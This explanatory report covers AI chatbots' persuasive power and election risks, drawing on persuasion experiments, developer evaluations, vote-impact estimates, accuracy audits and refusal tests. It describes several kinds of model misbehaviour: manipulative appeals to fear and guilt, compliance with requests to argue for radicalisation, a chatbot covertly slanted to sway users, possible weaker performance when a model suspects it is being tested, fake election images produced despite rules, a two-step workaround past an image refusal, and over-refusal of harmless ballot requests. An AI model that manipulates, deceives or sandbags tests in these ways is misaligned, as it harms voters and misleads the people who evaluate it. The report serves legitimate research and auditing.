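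In a separate experiment, AI also outperformed professional canvassers at raising money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised them by about 7 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, although giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than abandoning a political party.

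In September 2026, the researchers asked the participants for their opinions again. Among those who answered, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect suggests that participants had not simply been trying to please the researchers. There was no remaining effect on donations in the later survey. A single chat long before an election would therefore probably have little influence by polling day, while one in the final week could have much more.

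### Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Developers can test how persuasive a model is before releasing it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in Britain, 421 of whom talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them of a position and could use manipulative tactics. The other 189 read cards with common arguments for or against the same position. Google measured changes in opinion and whether people were willing to sign a petition or donate money.

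Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for harmful manipulation and was not close to the alert level, an earlier point that prompts closer examination.

Google separately counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor, even when instructed only to help someone make a decision. Google found no sign that the cues made the model more effective, and it relied mainly on the measured changes in people to judge whether the model had reached the threshold.

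Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of openly harmful answers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more worrying result. When asked to argue for harmful positions, including ones that promote radicalisation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed to almost none of the extreme ones. Both findings can be true, because a model may answer most prompts on a dangerous subject harmlessly and still obey a direct request to persuade. Neither test measured whether the arguments would change anyone's opinion.

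### Google's larger study

In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a much larger study of the same model. It covered public policy, investments and health supplements, and involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some participants read one-sided cards. Others talked to a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive anyone.

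The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose 20 of 100 people who read a card change sides. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 33 of 100 chatbot users change sides, the odds are 33 to 67, or about 0.49. The odds ratio is then about 2, although the share of people who change sides is only 1.65 times as high among chatbot users.

On public policy, both versions of the chatbot changed more opinions than the cards and made people more willing to sign a petition, but neither significantly increased donations. Telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies with manipulative cues from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make it significantly more effective. Beliefs changed less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it attacked an outside group. These are only correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign the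 cues.

Assessors therefore need to measure manipulation and its effects separately. A developer could train a model to use fewer manipulative cues without making it less persuasive. Such training could still be worthwhile, because manipulation interferes with a person's reasoning even when it fails to persuade them.

The effects also varied by subject and country. Compared with the cards, the model did best on investments and worst on health, where the version told not to deceive was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing beliefs. This may be partly because the health cards were better, since they looked like reviews from other consumers. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States, so tests on British adults alone provide little evidence of how a model would affect an Indian election.

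Even this study tested only text conversations in which the model itself tried to change someone's mind. It did not test the model's use as a tool for producing propaganda. In Google's summary of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company plans to examine audio, video and models that can act on their own.

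### What other developers have tested

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness before deciding in 2025 to stop assessing persuasion ahead of release. The model's 2024 system card reports that its written arguments were no more persuasive than human ones overall, but were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. In voice conversations, GPT-4o had about 65% of the effect of a human speaker, and little of that effect remained a week later. These results fit OpenAI's rating of barely Medium for persuasion. They are weak evidence about its current models, which are far more capable, and there is now much better evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people, at least in text.

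Anthropic's *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*, published in April 2024, found that arguments by Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as arguments written by people. Participants read a single argument and could not reply, so the study did not measure the extra effect of conversation. Anthropic's later tests of Claude Mythos Preview examined whether the model could run an influence operation, which is a different ability from changing one person's mind. The comparison by Chen and colleagues is important because it tested a more recent Claude model in conversation and found it more persuasive than competing models. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation.

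Some researchers replace human participants with AI models, which makes tests much cheaper and avoids exposing people to manipulation. Shanghai AI Lab measured how far models could change one another's stated opinions and found that recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much better at this than earlier models. The lab also trained models to resist, which reduced the changes in opinion by up to 62%.

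Tests with simulated people can compare models quickly, but real people may react differently. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary AI models playing human participants did not change their minds as people do, and were too easily moved by a poor persuader. A more structured simulation, which kept track of several related beliefs, behaved much more like a person. In Google's study, Gemini used more manipulative cues with simulated users than with real ones. Developers could use simulations to decide which models and instructions to test on people, but a reassuring result from a simulation alone is weak evidence.

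### Why "no better than the last model" does not mean safe

Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, but the test could have missed a real increase. Suppose that 421 people talk to each of two models and about half in each group end up signing a petition. The margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so the test would usually miss a 4-point increase. If three models in a row each gained 4 points, the third would be 12 points more effective than the starting model, even if no single comparison had shown a significant difference.

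The previous model may already have been dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro also outperformed the printed arguments, so matching it does not show that a model has little influence. Comparing a model with the last one helps estimate marginal risk. To judge the total danger, an assessor needs a fixed comparison, such as a neutral chat, and a stated limit on how large an effect is acceptable.

Google has an alert level for manipulation but did not disclose it in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. For cyberattacks, the report says that the model solved 11 of 12 difficult challenges and had reached the alert level. For manipulation, it says only that the results were not near the level. Readers cannot tell whether that level means 10 more people in every 100 changing sides or 50, or whether Google set it sensibly. A threshold for changes in people's opinions would be hard to exploit if published, unlike test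 questions, some of which are kept secret so that developers can't train models to pass them.

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Google examined this possibility for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026, in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. If a model argued less forcefully because it suspected a persuasion experiment, even a large and careful study would underestimate how persuasive it could be in a real campaign.

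Paid participants agree to give a chatbot their attention for several minutes, and they hear from only one side, so an experiment probably overstates the effect the same chatbot would have in a contested election.

Studies of single conversations may understate how much chatbots change opinions. People return to chatbots for months, and may come to trust one that has helped them with their work or health. Nobody knows whether ten openly persuasive conversations would have ten times the effect of one, or hardly any more. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues studied repeated use, but its chatbot slipped in political arguments only when the subject came up.

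## Estimating how many votes could change

A chatbot that moves opinions by 10 points in an experiment would not win a campaign 10% of the vote. Most voters never have the conversation, and its effect on those who do may fade before polling day. An opinion about a policy may not decide their vote, and the opposing campaign can use a chatbot too. A rough estimate allows for these losses one at a time:

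votes gained = voters × share who have the conversation × effect on their vote × share of the effect that lasts until polling day

The assessor then subtracts the votes the opponent gains in the same way. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so a lead of 10,000 disappears if 5,000 people switch.

### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues measured how often persuasive conversations take place as well as their effect. The researchers built their own chatbot service, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, which gave people time to get used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

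- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached;
- 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction;
- 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, and at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it was relevant, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it relates to many everyday questions. A company trying to change minds about abortion would have had far fewer opportunities, since abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations.

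The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. All three groups got these changes, so the comparison between them stayed fair. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention, a share that would have taken another 11 weeks to reach at the earlier pace. Some mentions were too hedged to count as persuasion, and only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

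| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on a three-question opinion scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| 95% interval | 0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Effect on a yes-or-no item | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The intervals show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the yes-or-no item, the researchers treated a question about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month as a referendum and counted neutral answers as votes against. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the opinion scale and indistinguishable from zero on the yes-or-no item.

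### Why the covert effect was so small

Low exposure is part of the explanation. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 standard deviations for those it reached, still only a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot the most chances to make the argument had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

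A passing remark is probably just a weak argument. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in an open one. An earlier pilot with the same volunteers supports this explanation, because the persuasion was also covert but the whole conversation was about the subject. The researchers paid them to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to defend it, and opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

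The covert effect may also fade quickly. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to influence them within a day of the final survey, the average effect was 0.10 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. These people were not a random group, so this is only weak evidence that a slanted chatbot would have the most effect in the last days of a campaign.

The experiment tested one policy of low political importance and did not ask about candidates. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which probably gave the model more chances to persuade them than ordinary use would. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited enrolled, and those who stayed were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters overall. But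 the instruction was deliberately restrained. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the effect was already so small, and as a result nobody knows how much of it would have lasted.

### A race with one million voters

Suppose that candidate A is about to beat candidate B by 505,000 votes to 495,000. The company behind a popular chatbot prefers B and gives the chatbot a hidden slant for eight weeks. A quarter of the voters use it. If the slant has the 1-point effect from the experiment, B gains:

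1,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 2,500 votes

The margin shrinks by 5,000, and A still wins by 5,000.

The 1-point figure is an intention-to-treat effect, so it already includes the 40% of users who never saw a mention of basic income. Multiplying the vote estimate by the 60% who did see one would count the lack of exposure twice and wrongly reduce the estimate to 1,500 votes.

The uncertainty matters more than the estimate. At the lower end of the interval, −1.6 points, the slant backfires and B loses 4,000 votes. At the upper end, 3.7 points, B gains 9,250 votes, the margin moves by 18,500, and B wins. Any effect above 2 points would change the winner, so the experiment does not rule out that outcome in a race this close. The opinion scale is a more precise measure and allows a rough cross-check. On that scale, the covert effect was about 9% of the effect of an open conversation, and 9% of 21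 points is about 2 points, close to what B needs.

However, the chatbot in the experiment argued against each person's own view, so nearly everyone was a potential convert. About half the conversations of a chatbot that favoured B would be with people who already supported B. If it had no effect on their votes, all these figures would halve, and even the upper end of the interval would give B only 4,625 extra votes, short of the 5,000 needed.

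No realistic experiment could rule out a changed result in a much closer race. If A led by 1,000 votes, an effect of 0.2 points among the chatbot's users would produce a tie. The margin of error on the yes-or-no item was about 2.65 points, and reducing it to 0.2 points would take roughly 175 times as many people, or about 450,000. An assessor can therefore say that a covert slant is unlikely to overturn a clear lead, but not that it could never decide an election.

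### One open conversation with 2% of voters

Suppose instead that B's campaign offers a chatbot that argues openly for B, and that 2% of voters, or 20,000 people, have one conversation with it. With an effect of 21 points, B gains 4,200 votes, more than the covert slant gained from a quarter of the electorate. This cuts A's winning margin by 8,400 votes, to 1,600. Even at the upper end of the interval, 24.9 points, A wins by 40 votes.

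But the 21-point effect was on opinions about an unfamiliar policy. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, participants said before and after the chat how they would vote if the election were held that day. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris raised her share by 2.1 points (interval 1.2 to 3.1), and the one supporting Donald Trump raised his by 1.4 points (interval 0.6 to 2.3). Applying the larger effect to B's 20,000 conversations gives about 426 votes, a tenth of the earlier figure. The margin would move by between 426 and 852 votes, because a vote taken from the opponent changes it by two, but some of the votes would come from people who were undecided or planning not to vote, and each of those changes it by one.

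In Canada, talking to a chatbot that supported Mark Carney raised his share by 5 points, which would give B 1,000 votes. In the same experiment, the difference between people who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot and people who talked to one supporting his opponent was 8.4 points. That difference includes the effects of both chatbots, so an assessor who used it for a campaign by one side would overestimate the gain.

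### Fading and the other side's reply

When Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, about half of the change in support for Harris at the ballot box remained. If everyone who did not reply had gone back to their original choice, 37% of the change would have remained. B's 426 votes would fall to 213 if half of the change lasted, or to 158 if 37% did.

Effects on policy opinions fade similarly. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot raised support for cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 13 points at first, but only about 5 points remained five weeks later. The effect of a video of a teacher making the same case faded just as fast. In the social media pilot, the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after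 three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Trying to persuade voters in the final week before an election avoids much of this loss, but many Americans have already voted by then.

Candidate A can use the same tools. Suppose A's campaign also has a chatbot talk to 20,000 voters, and its effect is as large and lasts as long as the researchers found for the pro-Trump chatbot. A would gain 282 votes at first, and 178 of them (63%) would remain after a month.

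| Assumptions, each added to those above | B's net gain in votes |
|---|---|
| 20,000 open conversations, with the effect measured for basic income | 4,200 |
| The effect measured for the American presidential vote instead | 426 |
| Half of that effect lasts a month | 213 |
| A's campaign holds as many conversations | 35 |

The last figure is too small to distinguish from zero, because the two chatbots' effects are not clearly different. The gains can cancel almost entirely when both campaigns reach the same number of people. If A's campaign reached only half as many people as B's, B would have a net gain of about 124 votes.

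The subtraction is an assumption, because there appears to be no published experiment in which the same voters talk to two chatbots that support opposing candidates. The arguments might cancel out, or voters might come to distrust both chatbots. The nearest evidence concerns a race in which only one side has a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person. A campaign that relied on human volunteers would therefore struggle to win those voters back, even if it could reach as many of them. A hidden slant is even harder to counter, because the losing campaign may not know it exists.

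### People who already agree

A campaign can also gain votes by getting its own supporters to the polls, and an experiment that measures only opinions may miss this effect. In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot raised her supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.4 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his supporters' by 2.6 points. Neither made the other side's supporters less likely to vote. If B's 20,000 conversations were all with B's own supporters, an effect of this size would add about 470 votes. Each would change the margin by only one vote, because A would lose none.

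Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the model to supply information about the issue was the most effective instruction for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already sympathised with the cause, but changed opinions mainly among those who did not.

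An assessor therefore can't convert opinion changes into actions at a fixed rate, and a model with unremarkable results in an opinion test could still be good at mobilising supporters. The 19.7 points are also not a forecast of turnout, because signing an online petition takes a minute, while voting can mean registering weeks ahead and queuing on a working day.

### How many people would have the conversation

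The assumption that 2% of voters would talk to B's chatbot may be too high. Chen and colleagues tested this by advertising a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering $1 to anyone who talked to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If B's campaign showed the same advertisement to all one million voters, it could expect about 8,800 conversations. Based on the effect measured for the presidential vote, B would gain fewer than 200 votes from these conversations, before accounting for any fading of the effect.

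Voters sometimes ask chatbots how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary. She asked Claude for help with strategic voting, and it advised her to choose the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. A chatbot has far more influence when it answers a request like this than when it makes a passing remark, because the voter wants a recommendation and may act on it without changing her opinion of any candidate.

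Requests for a voting recommendation are rare. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that about half a percent of American conversations with the model are about politics, and that only 3% of those end in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states with primaries in May. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure of about 0.01% for voting recommendation requests in the last week of September 2026.

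That figure gives a rough upper limit on how many votes could change in the race between A and B. Someone who has ten conversations a week for eight weeks has 80 in all. If one conversation in 10,000 is a request for a recommendation, and nobody asks twice, about 0.8% of users ask. Among 250,000 users, that is 2,000 people. Even if the slanted chatbot switched every one of them from A to B, A would still win. But the share of such requests probably rises as polling day approaches. At three in 10,000, the same calculation gives 6,000 people, enough in principle to change the winner.

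These risks depend on someone making the chatbot favor one side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models discussing a topic without instructions to persuade had no measurable effect on people's views, while models told to argue a side had a large one. To estimate how many votes could change, an assessor therefore needs to know what instructions the chatbots have as well as how many voters use them.

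### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Ordinary campaigning often changes no more than a few hundred votes, so an estimate of that size is not necessarily negligible. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found an average effect on candidate choice of zero. They ran nine more experiments, mostly to test personal contact, and again found an average effect of zero.

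Some voters can be open to persuasion even when the average effect is zero. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to trade unions, used early experiments to find which voters responded to its message. In one state, targeting those voters produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition. A campaign with a chatbot could run the same kind of test more cheaply, so an assessor who uses only the average effect may underestimate what a skilled campaign could do.

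### The cost of each persuaded voter

Cost is another way to compare chatbots with advertising. Chen and colleagues estimated the cost per supporter gained by dividing the price of reaching one person by the chance of winning that person's support. For chatbots, they used the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks. They recruited people in two ways on Meta and priced a third option, the paid survey site Prolific.

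| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, users from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The comparison doesn't settle which method is cheaper, because the estimate favoring chatbots depends heavily on one assumption. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would carry over to the real world, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, partly because field experiments find such small effects, but assumed that the chatbots' whole effect would carry over. With the experts' median, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded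 voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If advertising has no effect, as the field experiments suggest for general elections, it would not persuade voters however much was spent.

Newer models may have lowered the cost of using chatbots. The models in the 2025 study were about as persuasive as the advertisements. In the later experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of an advertisement on the same immigration policy. If that advantage lasted as well as the earlier effect did, the $48 to $74 range would fall to roughly $32 to $49.

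The number of people available to recruit is a tighter limit than price. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, enough to produce an estimated 5,500 extra supporters nationwide, while showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000. Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots did not yet pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as more people used them.

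These prices are also for changing someone's position on a policy, not their vote. A month after the pro-Harris conversations, an effect of about 1.1 points remained. At that rate, each vote would cost about $220 to $350, and B's campaign would need about $1.1 million to $1.7 million to switch 5,000 voters. A well-funded campaign could afford that, but about 470,000 people, nearly half of the electorate, would have to have the conversation. If targeting brought in 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, as Working America's did, about 89,000 conversations would be enough, still ten times as many as the Meta advertisement would be likely to attract.

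## Testing what chatbots tell voters and refuse to make

Estimating how many votes a chatbot could change requires many assumptions, but two simpler tests need no theory of persuasion. In an audit, testers ask a model the questions that voters ask, and experts grade the answers for accuracy, completeness and sources. In a refusal test, testers request false election material, such as a fake photograph of ballot fraud, and count how often the model refuses. The scores on both depend heavily on the test setup.

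### An early audit

In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and other experts tested five leading models on 26 questions, as Angwin, Nelson and Palta reported in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024). A majority of graders judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful, for example because they could discourage someone from voting. GPT-4 did best, but about one in five of its answers was inaccurate.

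Some of the mistakes could have kept people from voting. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019, yet four of the five models gave a deadline weeks before the election. Anyone who asked one of those four in the last few days would have concluded that it was too late to register.

The share of answers rated inaccurate also depends on how graders' opinions are combined. It would have been 63% instead of 51% if one grader's objection had been enough to mark an answer as inaccurate.

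Meta called the analysis of its model "meaningless" because the testers had used the programming interface, which lets software developers send questions directly to the model. Meta said its public chatbot mostly referred people to state election authorities. Angwin and colleagues replied that voters also use apps that other companies build on these interfaces. Both points are reasonable, since a test through the interface measures the model rather than Meta's chatbot.

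### The 2026 audits

Accuracy has improved since then. In autumn 2025, States United collected 497 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries, and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it collected another 402 and found no errors.

Finding no errors in the second round is weaker evidence than it seems. During that round, Google began replacing its written summaries on election topics with lists of links, which cannot give a wrong deadline. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists. That leaves at most 323 written answers, and finding no errors in that many is compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. The second round also covered only three states, down from six.

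Accurate answers often left things out. When the testers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates 89% of the time. It mentioned the state's official election website in 88% of its answers about where to vote, but in only 34% of its other answers. According to States United, this is because no chatbot can match a voter's address to a precinct map, so it has to send the voter to the official lookup tool.

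*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a larger audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found many more errors. In June 2026, ISD asked six models 15 voting questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish. It had already compiled the correct answers from official sources. In English, 71% of the models' answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something important, such as a deadline or a required step, and 12% were outdated or wrong.

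| When | What the testers examined | Answers graded | Share outdated or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Five models, in English | 130 | 51% |
| September–October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries | 497 | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries | 402 | 0% |
| June 2026 | Six models, in English | 900 | 12% |
| June 2026 | The same six models, in Spanish | 900 | 18% |

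Of the six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89% of the English questions and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%, while the other four scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.

All six models made some of the same mistakes. In 2025, a court ruled that Pennsylvania could not reject a postal ballot just because the date on the outer envelope was missing or wrong. Every model gave the old rule in at least one language, so a voter who checked one chatbot against another could easily have got the same wrong answer from both.

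### Why the scores differ

States United and ISD tested a few months apart, but ISD's test was harder. ISD chose its ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and more than half of its questions were about rules specific to one state. The 12% therefore applies to difficult cases, not the whole country. Questions from particular groups of voters can be even harder. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) asked chatbots about voting with a disability and found that a quarter of the answers could discourage or prevent someone from voting.

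The wording of a question also changes the answer. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits from an identity document on their ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked chatbots directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, only nine mentioned the four digits, and four of those explained the alternative. Voters who have never heard of a rule can't ask about it, so an audit that names each rule in its questions will make chatbots look more helpful than they are.

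In Georgia, 7% of answers were outdated or wrong, compared with 28% in Ohio. An average across states hides such differences, and one of the states with the highest error rates may decide a close election.

In Spanish, only 55% of answers were accurate and complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. Omissions accounted for most of the gap. For the simple question of whether people can vote by post, the share was 77% in English and 42% in Spanish. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so a tester who doesn't check the content could easily miss the problem.

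A model may not know about a rule that changed last month unless it searches the web. ISD turned web search on, but the models still gave some answers without citing a source, probably because they had not searched. Only a third of those answers were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. But citing more sources did not clearly help, since Gemini cited three times as many as GPT-5.5 and was slightly less accurate.

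A chatbot can also answer the same question differently each time. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once in each language, and they queried five of the six models through the programming interface. If a model gets a question wrong one time in ten, a single run will probably miss the problem, while ten runs have about a 65% chance of catching it (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Developers can repeat each question many times and test the finished app, with the standing instructions and filters that voters will encounter.

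### Advice on whom to vote for

Graders can check a registration deadline against the law, but they have no official answer for whom to vote for. Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority instead compared the advice of four chatbots with established online voting guides, which match a user's opinions to party positions. In more than half of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first. They rarely recommended some of the smaller parties, even to users whose views closely matched those parties' positions. A chatbot can therefore skew voting advice even if no one has told it to favour a party.

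American chatbots usually decline requests for voting advice at first. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’*, reprinted from the New York Times, describes a voter in Atlanta who asked ChatGPT which candidate in the Republican primary was the most libertarian. ChatGPT resisted, and a tester who asked only once would have recorded a refusal. When the voter told it to go by the candidates' voting history, it suggested Brad Raffensperger.

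The political scientist Yamil Velez told the New York Times that chatbots probably favour candidates who get more local press and post more online, because their views are easier to find. Campaigns have started to exploit this by formatting their material so that models will use it in their answers, according to CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts, but voters shouldn’t rely on it*. An audit of voting advice therefore goes out of date quickly, even if the developer changes nothing.

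### Requests for false election material

In early 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) wrote 40 requests for misleading election images and tried them on four popular image generators. *Fake Image Factories* (CCDH, 2024) reports that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Midjourney did so most often, in 65% of cases, although its rules prohibited using it to try to influence an election.

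The Brennan Center ran a broader test between February and August 2026. It first gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by non-citizens, drawn partly from election deniers' social media posts. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that none of the chatbots endorsed the claims, even under pressure. But they made small mistakes in their rebuttals. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker could not rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

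ISD found a similar result when it asked six models leading questions about disputed claims. The models rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in 1%. They did best on well-known fraud stories, which journalists have checked many times. Five of the six failed to refute a vaguer claim about people collecting other voters' ballots in North Carolina. The models may therefore rely on published fact-checks, which don't yet exist when a new rumour appears.

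Every tool that the Brennan Center tested produced convincing fake images, including one of a person stuffing postal ballots into a drop box and one of a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether these images were real, most answered incorrectly, sometimes about images they had generated themselves.

California began requiring companies to put hidden labels in AI-generated images, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots didn't check for the labels. Chatbots therefore remained bad at identifying these images, which is a practical reason for voters not to use one to check a suspicious picture.

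The researchers repeated their image requests on six generators in October, weeks before the midterms. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real improvements. ChatGPT now responded to requests for scenes of fraud with cartoons. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark to its images, and Meta AI produced a fake presidential order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. A refusal rate measured at release may therefore be out of date by election day.

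These tests also show that refusals are hard to count. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image generator, for a scene of someone tampering with postal ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. They then asked Gemini to replace the letters with ballots, and it did. A tester who looked only at Runway would probably have concluded that its safeguards worked. Two versions of ChatGPT also behaved differently in the first round. The slower one offered to label a fake Homeland Security memo as fictional and would not remove the label, while the faster one removed it on request. OpenAI has since fixed this.

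A high refusal rate can also be misleading because the model may be refusing harmless requests too. A model that refused every request mentioning a ballot would get a perfect score on harmful ballot requests, but it would also refuse a teacher who wanted a sample ballot for a lesson. Testers should therefore pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one. To estimate how much risk a model adds, they also need to know which of the harmful requests other tools will fulfill.

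### The developers' own tests and rules

Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes how the company combined expert judgement with large automated tests. Outside experts first tried questions an ordinary voter might ask, such as which identity documents Ohio accepts, and then attempted deliberate misuse. They found that an earlier version of Claude, which had no internet access, sometimes gave outdated voting information.

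Anthropic then had a model write hundreds of questions based on the experts' examples. One set contained more than 700 questions about running elections in the European Union. Staff checked a sample of 64 and found 89% relevant. The company changed Claude's instructions and training and ran the tests again. Claude mentioned the date its knowledge ended 47.2% more often when that was appropriate, and referred people to reliable sources 10.4% more often.

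Repeating the test after a fix is good practice because it shows whether the fix worked. But these two figures measure how often Claude warned users and sent them elsewhere, not whether its answers became more accurate.

Anthropic also added a banner offering American users a link to TurboVote, a voting information service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. The banner did not appear in apps that reached Claude through the programming interface. For 2024, OpenAI had promised to direct people to CanIVote.org, but none of the GPT-4 answers that Angwin and colleagues collected through the interface mentioned it. In 2026, both companies worked with Democracy Works on the accuracy of their election answers. De la Fuente and colleagues caution that their June test may have come too early to show the full benefit of that work.

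Besides covering voting information, OpenAI's rules for 2026 ban political advertisements from its platform and prohibit customers from using its products to make or distribute campaign messages at scale. Campaigns may still use the products for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. A refusal test can't fully check the rule against messages at scale, because a request for a friendly letter to a voter looks the same whether the campaign plans to send it once or a million times.

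Anthropic's main commitment on political questions in 2026 is to balance. It says Claude should treat different viewpoints with equal depth and help users reach their own conclusions. Testers can check for balance by asking the same question about rival candidates and comparing the answers.

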